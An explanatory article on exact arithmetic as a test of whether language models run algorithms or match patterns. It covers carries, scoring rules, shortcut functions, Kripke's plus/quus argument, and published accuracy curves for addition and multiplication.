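# Exact arithmetic as a test of whether language models carry out algorithms or match patterns

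## What does exact arithmetic ask of a language model?

A language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue a text piece by piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. A model answers 2847 + 1956 the same way it answers a question about French history, by writing a likely continuation. Researchers test how well this works for arithmetic by giving a model longer and longer numbers to add, multiply, divide or raise to a power. They count an answer as right only if every digit is right.

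The test is meant to show how a model arrives at its answers. School arithmetic is an algorithm, a fixed, finite procedure that gives the right answer for numbers of any length. A model that has learned the procedure should handle thirty-digit numbers the same way as three-digit ones, only with more steps. A model that matches patterns instead relies on regularities in its training data that hold only for some inputs, so its accuracy should drop on others. Researchers disagree about how well the test distinguishes the two.

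The best models now do very well on exact arithmetic, at least when they have room to work. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested ten language models on 220 sums and products, with 10 to 1,000 digits per number in the sums and 2 to 20 in the products. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon got 207. All three solved every product and made errors only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Earlier the same year, *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) reported that most of the leading models it tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, already made a noticeable number of errors on 20-digit sums. Those models were older. They were also told to write only the answer, and that instruction matters because of the order in which a language model writes.

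### Writing from the left

A model reads and writes text in tokens, chunks that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. For numbers, a token is often one digit or a group of up to three, and the way a number is split affects accuracy. To write each token, the network runs once through its layers and gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The software picks a token, usually one of the highest-scoring, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the result. So the answer to a sum appears from left to right, thousands before hundreds before tens, and the model cannot change a digit it has already written.

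People add from right to left, and for a good reason. Here is 2847 + 1956, column by column:

| Column | Digits | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 + 6 | 0 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| Tens | 4 + 5 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 8 + 9 | 1 | 18 | 8 | 1 |
| Thousands | 2 + 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The carry is the amount that passes to the next column when a column's total is 10 or more, and here every column but the last produces one. The result is 4803. Now change the final 6 of the second operand to a 2. The units column totals 9, nothing passes to the tens, and the answer becomes 4799. A change in the last digit read has altered the second digit written, from 8 to 7. (The first digit is safe in this example, since 8 + 9 carries whatever happens to its right.)

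It can reach the first digit too. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, use 147 + 255 = 402 to show it. The middle column totals 9, one short of a carry, and only the 7 + 5 in the units tips it over; without that the answer would begin with a 3. They write the school procedure as a short rule. Number the columns from the right, starting at 0. Add up the digits in column $i$, add the carry $c_i$ that arrives from the right, and call the total $T_i$. Then

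$$\text{digit}_i = T_i \bmod 10, \qquad c_{i+1} = \lfloor T_i / 10 \rfloor, \qquad c_0 = 0,$$

where "mod 10" means the remainder after dividing by 10 and the half-brackets mean rounding down. The rule covers any number of operands. With two of them the carry is never more than 1, while with four it can be 3.

Before writing a digit of a two-number sum, a model must determine whether the column to the right will pass on a carry. It will if that column's digits total 10 or more, and it won't if they total 8 or less. If they total exactly 9, the column passes on a carry only if it receives one, so the model must also check the next column to the right. Only ten of the hundred possible digit pairs total 9, so in random sums checking one column is usually enough, but in the worst case the model must check every column to the right.

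### Three conditions of testing

A researcher can let a model deal with this in three ways, and a score means little until one knows which of them applied.

In the first condition, the model answers without writing any intermediate steps first. Baeumel and colleagues prompted a model with "147 + 255 =" and looked at what it wrote next. The model therefore has to work out the carries internally, in the single run that produces the first digit.

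In the second case, the model writes out working, also called a scratchpad or chain of thought, before it answers. It can then start from the units, as schoolchildren do, write down each column's digit and carry, and finally copy the digits out in the usual order. Each step is a small sum whose inputs are already written down. A reasoning model is one trained to write long working of this kind before it answers.

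The difference between these two conditions can be very large. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) gave the same problems to the same models with reasoning turned down and turned up. The numbers had up to 15 significant digits, and many had decimal points. At its lowest setting, GPT-5 got 14.2 per cent of the multiplications exactly right and wrote an average of 21 tokens per problem. At its highest, it got 97.8 per cent right and wrote an average of 8,749 tokens. Either figure quoted alone as "GPT-5's accuracy at multiplication" would omit the more important finding, that accuracy depends heavily on the reasoning setting.

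In the third condition, tool use, the model hands the calculation to a program, such as a short Python script, and reports the result. Bie and colleagues included a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code, and it stayed close to perfect at lengths where the others' accuracy had dropped. It made its few errors when it miscopied the result or did not call the tool. Mohsenvand writes that tool use is exact but moves the computation outside the network. A right answer from a tool is evidence that the model set the problem up properly, but almost no evidence about whether the network can add.

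These conditions are hard to keep separate in practice. A reasoning model told to write just the answer may still produce pages of working before the reply that the user sees. Outsiders also cannot always rule out that a model used a calculator. Kreitner and colleagues told every model, in capital letters, not to use one, but they could not check whether the companies' closed systems complied, and they advise reading those systems' scores as upper bounds.

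### Why multiplication is harder

For 47 × 36, the school method multiplies 47 by each digit of 36 in turn, giving 47 × 6 = 282 and 47 × 30 = 1410, then adds the results to get 1692. Other methods are also sound. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) distinguishes the school method from splitting one operand into parts (40 × 36 + 7 × 36) and from rounding and correcting, where 49 × 51 becomes 50² − 1. Rounding is quick for numbers near a round number but helps little with others.

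To see what each digit of the answer depends on, it helps to arrange the same digit products by column. Write the operands as digits $a_i$ and $b_j$, again numbered from the right, so that in 47 × 36 we have $a_0 = 7$, $a_1 = 4$, $b_0 = 6$ and $b_1 = 3$. A product $a_i b_j$ belongs in column $i + j$. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, give the rule for each column. In the notation of the addition rule above, the total of column $k$ is

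$$s_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j.$$

Add the carry $c_k$ that arrives from the right, and call the result $T_k$. The rest is the same as in addition:

$$T_k = s_k + c_k, \qquad \text{digit}_k = T_k \bmod 10, \qquad c_{k+1} = \lfloor T_k / 10 \rfloor,$$

again with $c_0 = 0$ at the start. For 47 × 36:

| Column k | Products | Column total | Plus carry | Digit | New carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 × 6 | 42 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
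| 1 | 7 × 3 + 4 × 6 | 45 | 49 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 × 3 | 12 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Reading the digits from the bottom up gives 1692.

Bai and colleagues draw two conclusions from the formula. First, digit $k$ of the answer depends on every product with $i + j \le k$, because the products in lower columns affect it through the carry. The units digit of 47 × 36 needs one product, the tens digit needs three and the hundreds digit needs all four. A model that writes the answer from left to right therefore starts with the digits that depend on the most products. Second, to go on to the next column, a model needs to keep only the column total plus the incoming carry. This running number is modest, but it grows with the length of the operands. In 99 × 99 the second column comes to 170 and passes on a carry of 17, and longer operands produce larger carries.

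Exact arithmetic also requires many steps. Adding two n-digit numbers takes about n column sums. Long multiplication takes n² digit products, since every digit of one operand is multiplied by every digit of the other, and the products then have to be added up. Four-digit operands require 4 column sums for addition and 16 products for multiplication, while twenty-digit operands require 20 and 400. Researchers usually vary the difficulty of these tests by changing the digit count, meaning the number of digits in each operand. Increasing it adds far more work to multiplication than to addition.

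The school method of multiplying two n-digit numbers takes on the order of n² steps, but there are faster methods. Brent and Zimmermann's textbook *Modern Computer Arithmetic* (2010) describes some of them. The simplest, Karatsuba's algorithm, replaces one product of length n with three products of half the length and some extra additions, so the number of steps grows roughly as n to the power 1.585. Because of the extra additions, it becomes faster than the school method on a processor only when the numbers reach somewhere between 10 and 100 machine words, and ten 64-bit words hold more than 190 decimal digits. Ordinary software therefore also uses long multiplication for numbers of the length that researchers usually give to language models.

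### Division and powers

One difficulty with long division is that each digit of the quotient starts as a guess, even though the procedure runs from left to right, the direction in which a model writes. Mohsenvand uses the example 4100 ÷ 59. The first step is to find how many times 59 goes into 410. Going by the leading digits, 5 goes into 41 eight times, so the first guess is 8. But 8 × 59 = 472 is too large, and 7 × 59 = 413 is too large by 3, so the right digit is 6. Subtracting 6 × 59 = 354 from 410 leaves 56, and bringing down the final 0 makes 560. Then 9 × 59 = 531 fits, leaving 29, so the quotient is 69 with remainder 29.

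The general pattern is to estimate a digit, multiply, subtract, correct the estimate if the subtraction goes below zero, and carry the remainder to the next step. An estimate made this way is never too small, and it is at most two too large if the divisor begins with 5 or more. Otherwise, one first multiplies both numbers by a suitable small factor, which leaves the quotient unchanged. The work grows with the number of digits in the divisor times the number in the quotient, much as in multiplication. Because most divisions do not come out even, the tester must also ask for a remainder or fix the number of decimal places, a choice that doesn't arise when adding or multiplying whole numbers. Mohsenvand asked for ten decimal places in division problems set for a purpose-built system that works on a written sheet.

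Raising to a power is repeated multiplication with a growing result. The question "What is 7^30?" is short, but the answer, 22539340290692258087863249, has 26 digits. Multiplying by 7 repeatedly takes 29 multiplications, on numbers that grow from 1 digit to 25, and requires 381 products of single digits. Squaring cuts the number of multiplications to seven (7², 7³, 7⁶, 7⁷, 7¹⁴, 7¹⁵, 7³⁰), but some of them are long. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) notes that a product of n numbers, each no larger than R, can reach Rⁿ, and that the work in a single multiplication can grow with the square of the numbers' length. The number of digits in the operands is therefore a poor guide to the difficulty of computing a power, though it is a fair one for addition.

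Models use more tokens on powers than on addition and subtraction. In tests by Kreitner and colleagues, GPT-5 at its highest setting got 98.4 per cent of additions and subtractions exactly right, using about 3,800 tokens on each. On powers, a category that also included roots, it got 46.8 per cent exactly right and averaged 28,000 tokens.

### When close is wrong

All of these percentages use exact match, a scoring rule that counts an answer as right only if every digit is right. Harmless differences in format need not count against a model. Bie and colleagues, for instance, remove commas before scoring, so 1,234 and 1234 score the same.

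A close answer gets no credit in exact arithmetic. Suppose a model adds 2847 and 1956 correctly except that it forgets to carry from the units column. It writes 4793 instead of 4803, an error of about 0.2 per cent, and scores zero. A model that rounds both numbers to the nearest hundred and writes 4800 is closer but also scores zero.

Kreitner and colleagues also report a score that gives credit for close answers. It is based on relative error and is roughly the share of 15 significant digits that a model gets right before its first mistake. On this score, GPT-5's result for powers rises from 46.8 per cent to 78.6. The higher figure may well be more useful to an engineer who needs four good digits. But the score is too generous as a test of whether a model carried out a procedure, because a rough estimate supplies the leading digits of a sum or product.

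Small errors also grow when one result goes into the next calculation. Suppose someone working out 7³⁰ by repeated multiplication writes 16808 instead of 16807 for 7⁵ and makes no other mistake. The final answer is then 22540681359311922052764056, which is within 0.006 per cent of the correct value but first differs from it at the fourth digit.

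## Why would getting every digit right show that a model runs an algorithm?

Researchers usually see only a model's answer, but they want to know how the model produced it. A few unusual properties of arithmetic seem to make it possible to infer the method from the answer.

Addition has a short, known rule that works for every pair of numbers, whereas nobody can write down a rule for summarising a novel. In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) reasoned that because the rules of arithmetic are simple and well defined, one can check whether a model has learned them by testing it on longer numbers than it saw in training.

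Each sum also has a single correct answer, which a computer can check, and a short program can generate unlimited new problems. Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019) used such a program in *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models* to produce school mathematics questions, two million of each type for training. It drew the test questions from a range so wide that no question had more than a one in 100 million chance of coming up on any one draw. At most 2 per cent of the test questions could therefore have appeared in training.

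The difficulty of a sum is also easy to control, because a tester can raise the digit count and leave everything else alone. Making a reading test harder means changing the vocabulary, subject and sentence structure all at once. Bie and colleagues gave each model 100 random sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits.

Finally, there are too many problems to store. The first digit of a d-digit number can be any of nine digits, and each of the others any of ten, so there are 9·10^(d−1) such numbers. The number of ordered pairs is

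$$\left(9\cdot 10^{d-1}\right)^2 = 81\cdot 10^{2d-2}.$$

Three-digit numbers form 810,000 pairs, which a large model could plausibly memorise. Seven-digit numbers form 81 trillion pairs, far more than the number of parameters in a trillion-parameter network. Twenty-digit numbers form about 8 × 10³⁹ pairs, so a model that gets nearly all random twenty-digit sums right can't be looking them up. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, chose addition partly because its inputs are "too vast for memorization".

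### What a shortcut can score

There are too many possible long sums for a model to have memorised every answer, but it could still be using a shortcut. Suppose it checks only the next column to the right for a carry, and so misses the carry when that column's digits add up to 9 and it receives a carry itself. On random operands, this shortcut gets about 91 per cent of three-digit sums exactly right, 40 per cent of twenty-digit sums and less than 1 per cent of hundred-digit sums. The main reason to test longer numbers is that they expose the shortcut, which on short numbers would look like addition with occasional slips.

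A more careful shortcut that checks twenty columns to the right adds all numbers of up to twenty digits correctly. With longer numbers, it fails only when a carry arrives at a run of at least twenty columns that each total 9. This happens in fewer than one in a billion billion random hundred-digit sums, so no feasible number of random problems would reveal the error. A tester who suspects the shortcut can expose it with one sum, by adding a number made of twenty-one 5s to a number made of twenty 4s followed by a 5. The answer is 1 followed by 21 zeros, but the shortcut leaves out the leading 1.

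### What success and failure each assume

Some researchers conclude that a model runs an algorithm if its accuracy is high at every length they test. This assumes that any shortcut would have failed on some of the problems tested. The assumption is weak if the test uses only random sums, and much stronger if it also includes sums with long chains of carries. Even then, the conclusion goes beyond the evidence, since nobody can test every length.

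Others see accuracy collapse on long numbers and conclude that the model does not run an algorithm. This assumes that a model with the right procedure would carry it out without slips, and that it could read and write numbers of that length. People make slips even when they know the procedure. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* (2025) discusses o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model that got only 69.2 per cent of products right when one operand had six digits and the other eight. But it was perfect on four-digit operands, which would be enough for a nine-year-old to pass, because schools don't set longer problems. Bie and colleagues found that many errors in addition look like the school method with occasional random slips, which fits a model that has the procedure but executes it unreliably.

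Saxton and colleagues had better evidence than length alone. Their best network was a transformer, the design behind today's language models, with 30 million adjustable values. It answered 76 per cent of questions correctly when they resembled its training data and 50 per cent when they were harder. It scored at least 90 per cent on questions that involved only adding and subtracting several numbers, or only multiplying and dividing them, but about 50 per cent on questions that mixed all four operations with brackets. Mixed questions require intermediate values, and the researchers concluded that the network had learned "relatively shallow tricks" instead of a procedure.

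Some of the network's errors are more informative than these averages. It could correctly add a list such as −34 + 53 − 936 − 297 + 162 − 242 − 128. It could also add up to six 1s, but it gave 6 for seven 1s and other wrong answers for longer strings. It answered "Calculate 17 * 4." with 68, but answered 69 when the researchers removed the full stop. Adding seven 1s is easier than adding seven large numbers of mixed sign, so the length of the problem can't explain the mistake, and no method of multiplication depends on punctuation. An error on an easy problem is better evidence against an algorithm than an error on a hard one, although these are single examples from small, old networks.

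A network's performance on harder problems can also depend on what makes them harder. Saxton and colleagues found that their models did fairly well on larger numbers than they had seen in training, but failed completely when asked to add together more numbers than any training problem had included. Testing only larger numbers would have made the models look much better.

Nogueira and colleagues trained several sizes of T5, a language model from Google, to add or subtract two numbers, and counted an answer as right only if every digit matched. Three of the models, trained on numbers of up to 15 digits, got nothing right at 20 digits. But the largest, with three billion parameters, was trained on numbers of up to 50 digits and got 98.8 per cent of additions and 98.2 per cent of subtractions right on a test made up mostly of 60-digit numbers.

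The researchers concluded that models "cannot seem to learn" rules of addition that are independent of length. The 98.8 per cent score is some evidence against this, since the largest model came close to passing the check they had proposed. Their better evidence is how erratic the results were. One mid-sized model trained on up to 30 digits eventually reached 100 per cent on the lengths it had practised, while its accuracy at 60 digits varied between 20 and 50 per cent during training. Changing only the random seed that generated the training problems could move accuracy on longer numbers by 20 to 40 percentage points, even between models that were equally good on familiar lengths.

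Some errors in these experiments had little to do with addition. The researchers had the models write a place-value marker beside every digit, so that 832 became 8 hundreds, 3 tens and 2 units in a compact notation. On long sums, the mid-sized model wrote the markers in order from the 60th power of ten down to the 38th, jumped to the 27th, and then continued correctly to the end, leaving its answer ten digits short. Exact match gives this answer zero, the same score as an answer with a wrong carry in every column, even though the model skipped digits and may have had no trouble with carrying.

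In *Math is hard* (2023), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, used multiplication to argue against the models. His example was 47323 × 19223, which always equals 909690029, with "no partial credit for coming close". A calculator gets every such product right because its makers built an algorithm into it. He compared it with MathGLM, a model trained on 50 million arithmetic examples, which got about 85 per cent of five-digit products right and did worse on larger ones. Marcus took the decline as a sign that the model was generalising by similarity, doing well near its training examples and worse further away, and wrote that such models never arrive at the algorithm.

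His point about partial credit is sound but limited. Someone who carries out long multiplication correctly gets the exact product, so frequent near misses need explaining. But they can come from slips in the procedure as well as from matching similar problems, and in either case accuracy would fall as the numbers get longer. "Never" was also too strong as a forecast of scores, since the best models gave exact products in Mohsenvand's tests.

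### Answers, steps and instructions

People disagree partly because "runs an algorithm" can mean three things. It can mean that the system gives correct answers for numbers of any length, that it goes through the correct steps, getting each column total and carry right, or that it can carry out a procedure someone has just described to it. Exact match measures only whether the answers are correct, and only at the lengths tested.

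A pocket calculator uses correct steps and gives correct answers, up to the limit of its display, but it can't follow instructions for a new method. A child who has just learned long multiplication may follow her teacher's instructions faithfully and still get a long product wrong because of one bad carry.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, found that a language model can give correct answers without correct steps. They gave ten models a written rule for addition: add the last digits of the two numbers and the carry, put the resulting digit at the front of the answer, drop the last digits, and repeat until nothing is left. They asked for the state after every step and then the sum, on 100 problems at each length from 5 to 35 digits. Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B got 90 of the five-digit sums right, but it wrote every step correctly in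 only 24 of those 90. At 35 digits it got 39 sums right.

In 66 cases the model reached the right total even though it had written down at least one wrong state. It must have worked out at least part of the sum some other way, which is plausible because five-digit addition is fairly easy. Some of the 66 may involve only a copying error, since one miscopied state fails the whole sequence. Still, anyone who looked only at the sums would have credited the model with following the rule in 90 cases.

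Correct written steps would not show that a model runs the algorithm either. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* raises the problem that a model's written working is just more output. When a child shows her working, we take it as a record of how she got the answer, but a model might write plausible working and get the answer some other way. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out which steps it goes through.

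Yan and colleagues tried to go further by testing for three properties that anything adding by a rule should have. Its accuracy should never rise as the numbers get longer, it should give the same result for A + B and B + A, and its performance should hold up when a letter replaces each digit. The models failed all three tests. Some of the smaller ones got only one of A + B and B + A right in up to 20 per cent of pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, fell from 99.81 per cent accuracy on ordinary digits to 7.51 per cent on the substitute symbols.

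That fall is large, but the test with new symbols measures something different from the test of sums. A pocket calculator adds by an algorithm, yet it would score zero because it has no keys for the new symbols. To do well, a model must learn a new notation from the prompt and keep to it, which is closer to following instructions than to adding. Disagreement between A + B and B + A is also hard to interpret, because a system that makes random errors will sometimes get one order right and the other wrong. A disagreement that persists over repeated attempts would be better evidence of a flawed procedure.

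Models can also get worse at a task they already perform well when they are given instructions for it. Yan and colleagues put the rules of addition, with worked examples, into the prompt. For Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller and older model from Alibaba, a score for correct carrying dropped from 74 per cent to between 38 and 55 per cent, depending on the wording. For one Llama model, one version of the rules helped slightly. The researchers read the drop as a sign that the models rely on patterns and can't apply a stated rule. It is evidence that these models follow instructions poorly, but it tells us less about how they add without instructions, since a fluent adult who has to narrate each step may also get slower and clumsier.

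### Plus or quus

Even if a model got every digit right on every sum anyone ever gave it, a well-known philosophical argument holds that this would not settle which rule it follows. The philosopher Saul Kripke published the argument in 1982, in a book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, with addition as his main example.

Everyone has a largest number that they have ever added. Imagine someone who has only ever added numbers below 57, and who now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that the answer should have been 5, because all her life she has used "plus" to mean a different function, which Kripke calls quus. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* gives his definition:

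$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57,\\ 5 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Every sum she has ever done fits both plus and quus. The sceptic asks which fact about her makes it true that she meant plus and not quus. He accepts that 68 and 57 make 125, and that her memory and calculation are perfect.

The shortcuts described earlier are the same kind of function as quus. The one that checks twenty columns agrees with addition on every sum of up to twenty digits and differs from it on longer ones. Barman and colleagues apply the argument to language models, with the training examples and test questions in place of the person's past sums. They argue that success on a finite set of problems can't by itself establish that a model has acquired the rule for the rest. They also trained models that behaved much like quus. One of them, Meta's small model Llama-3.2-1B, learned from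 sums of up to 15 digits and got 94.4 per cent right within that range, but 0.1 per cent at 16 and 17 digits.

They present the collapse as what the plus and quus problem predicts, which goes too far. Kripke's argument implies that the past sums fit both plus and quus, not that a learner will pick the wrong one, and human learners mostly don't. How a network extends its examples depends on its design and training, and we need experiments to find out.

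One reply to the sceptic is to look at what the person would do with sums she has never tried. This is appealing for a model, since researchers can copy it and run it on as many new problems as they like. Kripke answers that a person's capacities are finite too, so one can define another function that matches addition for all numbers small enough for her to handle in a lifetime and gives 5 for the rest. A model has a similar limit, because it can read only so much text.

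The same reply has trouble with mistakes. Someone who always answers 10 to 6 + 5 and 11 to 6 + 6 may be adding badly or correctly computing something else. We can call her answers mistakes only if we already know that she meant to add. Similarly, a model that drops a carry may have slipped while adding or correctly followed a slightly different rule, and a single answer is consistent with both.

The philosopher David Lewis defended the obvious answer on the grounds that addition is a more natural candidate than quus. Adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, while quus changes at an arbitrary point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), Paul Boghossian objects that he sees no obvious notion of naturalness that covers both mathematical functions and physical properties. Another objection is that people know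 what they mean by "plus" without inferring it from the simplest account of their past behaviour. This matters little here, because a tester is outside the model and has to infer what it is doing. Preferring the simplest explanation seems reasonable for a system that has passed many varied tests. But a rule that is simple to write down need not be simple for a network to learn, and Llama-3.2-1B did not go on in the same way.

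Kripke's own solution, offered on Wittgenstein's behalf, is that we may say someone means plus if her answers agree with ours in enough cases, and that what counts as correct depends on a community that checks and corrects its members. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) applies this to machines, arguing that producing outputs that match arithmetic is not the same as following the rule of addition, because following a rule requires taking part in a practice where others can correct you and ask for your reasons. Barman and colleagues add that a model under test is not part of such a practice and is judged only against a fixed list of past judgements about particular problems. If this is right, neither a score nor a perfect set of steps could show that a model follows the rule. A calculator doesn't follow the rule in this sense either, yet we trust its sums. The argument concerns what a model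 means by "plus", but most people who give a model long sums only want to know how it will do on the next one.

Ordinary testing may be enough for practical purposes. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* points out that schools give children exams and manufacturers test chips, and that neither activity refutes Kripke's sceptic. The tests still provide a practical guarantee that we rely on. Kripke's argument applies to children as much as to language models, so it can't be a reason to trust one and doubt the other. Tests of chips do have an advantage over tests of models, though, because chip makers have the circuit design. They test a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, but the tests only need to confirm that the chip matches the design. Nobody designed the way a language model adds, so there is no design to check it against.

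### Patterns inside procedures

A model could both run an algorithm and match patterns, since school arithmetic combines the two. A child who multiplies 47 by 36 on paper recalls facts such as 7 × 6 = 42 from a memorised table and follows a procedure to combine them. In the early 1990s, Marcus and the psychologist Steven Pinker described a similar mixture in language, arguing that children learn irregular past tenses by similarity and regular ones by a more abstract rule.

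They also argued that the neural networks of the time could not learn that abstract rule. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* warns against concluding that neural networks must be bad at an ability because the ability depends on rules. People used to argue this about grammar, but language models now write grammatically, so either grammar doesn't depend on rules or networks can learn them. The same might turn out to be true of arithmetic.

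In one sense a language model always follows a rule, since it computes its scores for the next token through a fixed series of matrix multiplications. The interesting question is when, and for which inputs, this enormous rule amounts to a simple one such as column addition. The one-column shortcut is also a definite procedure, which a programmer could write in a few lines. It counts as a pattern only because it agrees with addition on some inputs and not on others. Testing longer numbers is one way to find inputs where a model's procedure differs from addition. Long runs of 9s, strings of identical numbers and operands in reverse order are other useful tests. They can expose a shortcut on numbers short enough that length limits, lost place markers and declining accuracy over long outputs can't explain the errors.

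## How does accuracy change as the numbers get longer?

Most published evidence on exact arithmetic comes from giving models random numbers of increasing length. Accuracy eventually falls for every operation researchers have tested this way, but the length at which this happens can be anywhere from three digits to three hundred. It depends on the operation, the model and, most of all, how much of its working the model writes out.

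### Addition

The most complete accuracy curves for addition are those that Bie and colleagues at Google published in February 2026. They gave each model 100 random sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits, 10,000 in total, using the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer." They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B. In a second run, Gemini 2.5 Pro could execute code, and its accuracy stayed close to perfect. They also tried several other wordings of the prompt, and none improved accuracy significantly.

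Bie and colleagues marked generously, using a program that searched each reply for the string of digits closest to the correct sum. "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999" passed if the sum was 1234. Accuracy still dropped well below 100 per cent for all six models working without code. The paper shows accuracy mainly in graphs, but it also counts almost 18,000 answers in which a model misaligned the two numbers or mishandled a carry. The six models answered 60,000 sums, so they got at least about three in ten wrong, averaged over all lengths. The larger models generally did better than the smaller ones.

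The curves are also jagged. Some of this is chance, since a score based on 100 problems can easily be five percentage points off. But GPT-5 was clearly more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, especially on long sums, so adding a digit to both numbers could raise its score. Column addition doesn't explain this pattern. It is probably because GPT-5 reads numbers in groups of three digits, and other lengths leave a shorter group at the end.

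Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, found that accuracy declined at much longer lengths for some of the same models. They put ten new sums in each prompt and usually sent ten prompts per length. The models had no access to tools. They fitted a curve to the results to estimate the length at which each model got half of its sums right.

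| Model | Sums tested | Digits at which half are right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24,830 | 344 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22,400 | 244 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8,970 | 79 |
| Grok 4 | 2,860 | 73 |

In the tests by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro made many mistakes on sums shorter than 100 digits, though a model that gets half of its 344-digit sums right should make few at that length. The prompts differed, and the amount of hidden reasoning may have differed too, because users can set it from very little to a lot and Bie and colleagues don't state which setting they used. Their curves are good evidence that these models often fail when simply asked for a long sum, but weaker evidence of how long a sum the models can manage.

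The best models in Mohsenvand's more recent tests go further still, with mistakes only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits.

The shape of the decline is informative as well as its position. Suppose a model has the same small chance $p$ of going wrong in every column. Its accuracy on an n-digit sum would then be

$$\text{accuracy}(n) = (1-p)^n.$$

For a model that gets half of its 344-digit sums right, the error rate per digit, $p$, would be about 0.2 per cent. Its accuracy would fall gradually with length, from 82 per cent on 100-digit sums to 71 per cent on 172-digit sums.

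Hou and colleagues found a cliff instead. Accuracy stayed close to perfect for longer than the formula allows and then fell faster. They tested 19 combinations of model and task, including two tasks other than addition, and the constant-error formula fitted badly every time. They got a much better fit by letting the error rate grow with length:

$$\text{accuracy}(n) = \exp\left(-\beta_0\, n\, \alpha^{\,n-1}\right).$$

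Here $\beta_0$ is the basic error rate and $\alpha$ is a number slightly above 1, between 1.003 and 1.10 in the results. If $\alpha$ were 1, the error rate would be constant again. Three other formulas with two adjustable values fitted about as well, so there is little reason to prefer this one. The data do show that a model is more likely to make a mistake in any given column when the whole sum is longer.

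We wouldn't quite expect this from a reliable procedure that occasionally slips. Someone adding on paper has about the same chance of a slip in each column, however many columns there are, unless she gets tired or loses her place. A model may well lose track of its position more often in a longer string of digits, but this is a guess, and Hou and colleagues leave the cause open. They do rule out the possibility that the numbers exceeded the amount of text these models can read, because the numbers were far too short.

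One of their other tasks suggests that carrying is not the main difficulty. They asked models to replace each letter in a string with the next one in a 13-letter alphabet. Nothing passes from one position to another, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell to 50% at 21 letters, compared with 344 digits for addition, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell to 50% at 16 letters. Addition is presumably far more common than letter shifting in training data. If so, the length a model can handle depends on how common the task was in training as well as on how many steps it takes.

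### Multiplication

Accuracy on products falls at much shorter lengths. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that, when told to write only the number, most models solve more than 90 per cent of three-digit products, but even the leading models fail on five-digit ones. Its test therefore uses 1,000 four-digit products, the length at which models differ most. Small models that anyone can download fail on shorter numbers. In *Close enough?* (2026), their accuracy was 66.6 per cent on products of one- and two-digit numbers and 26.5 per cent when both numbers had three digits.

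Digit count is a crude measure of difficulty for products, because 400 × 300 is much easier than 47 × 36. Balter and colleagues use a measure they call arithmetic load:

$$C = (\text{total digits in both operands}) \times (\text{non-zero digits in both operands}).$$

A problem's load is its total number of digits times its number of nonzero digits. The problem 47 × 36 has four digits, all nonzero, so its load is 4 × 4 = 16. Changing 47 to 40 reduces the load to 4 × 3 = 12, and 400 × 300 also has a load of 12, since only two of its six digits are nonzero. Two n-digit numbers without zeros have a load of 4n², four times the number of single-digit products in long multiplication, so the load is 36 for three-digit operands, 64 for four digits and 100 for five. Load ignores carries, but the researchers found that more complicated measures that count them predict accuracy only slightly better.

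They generated 10,000 products and gave each one to several models in different formats. For each model and format they then fitted a curve that gives the probability of a correct answer at any load:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1 C)}}.$$

The value $\beta_0$ reflects how well the model does on very easy problems, and $\beta_1$, which is negative, reflects how quickly it gets worse. Putting loads of 36, 64 and 100 into the published curves for typed numerals gives these estimates for operands without zeros:

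| Model | Load at which half are right | 3 × 3 digits | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74 | 97% | 72% | 8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 70 | 98% | 67% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69 | 99% | 68% | under 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 | 90% | 21% | under 1% |
| GPT-4o | 53 | 91% | 18% | under 1% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 51 | 86% | 18% | under 1% |

These are smoothed estimates, and load explains only 38 to 64 per cent of the variation in whether an answer is right. Still, all six models go from mostly right at three digits to almost always wrong at five.

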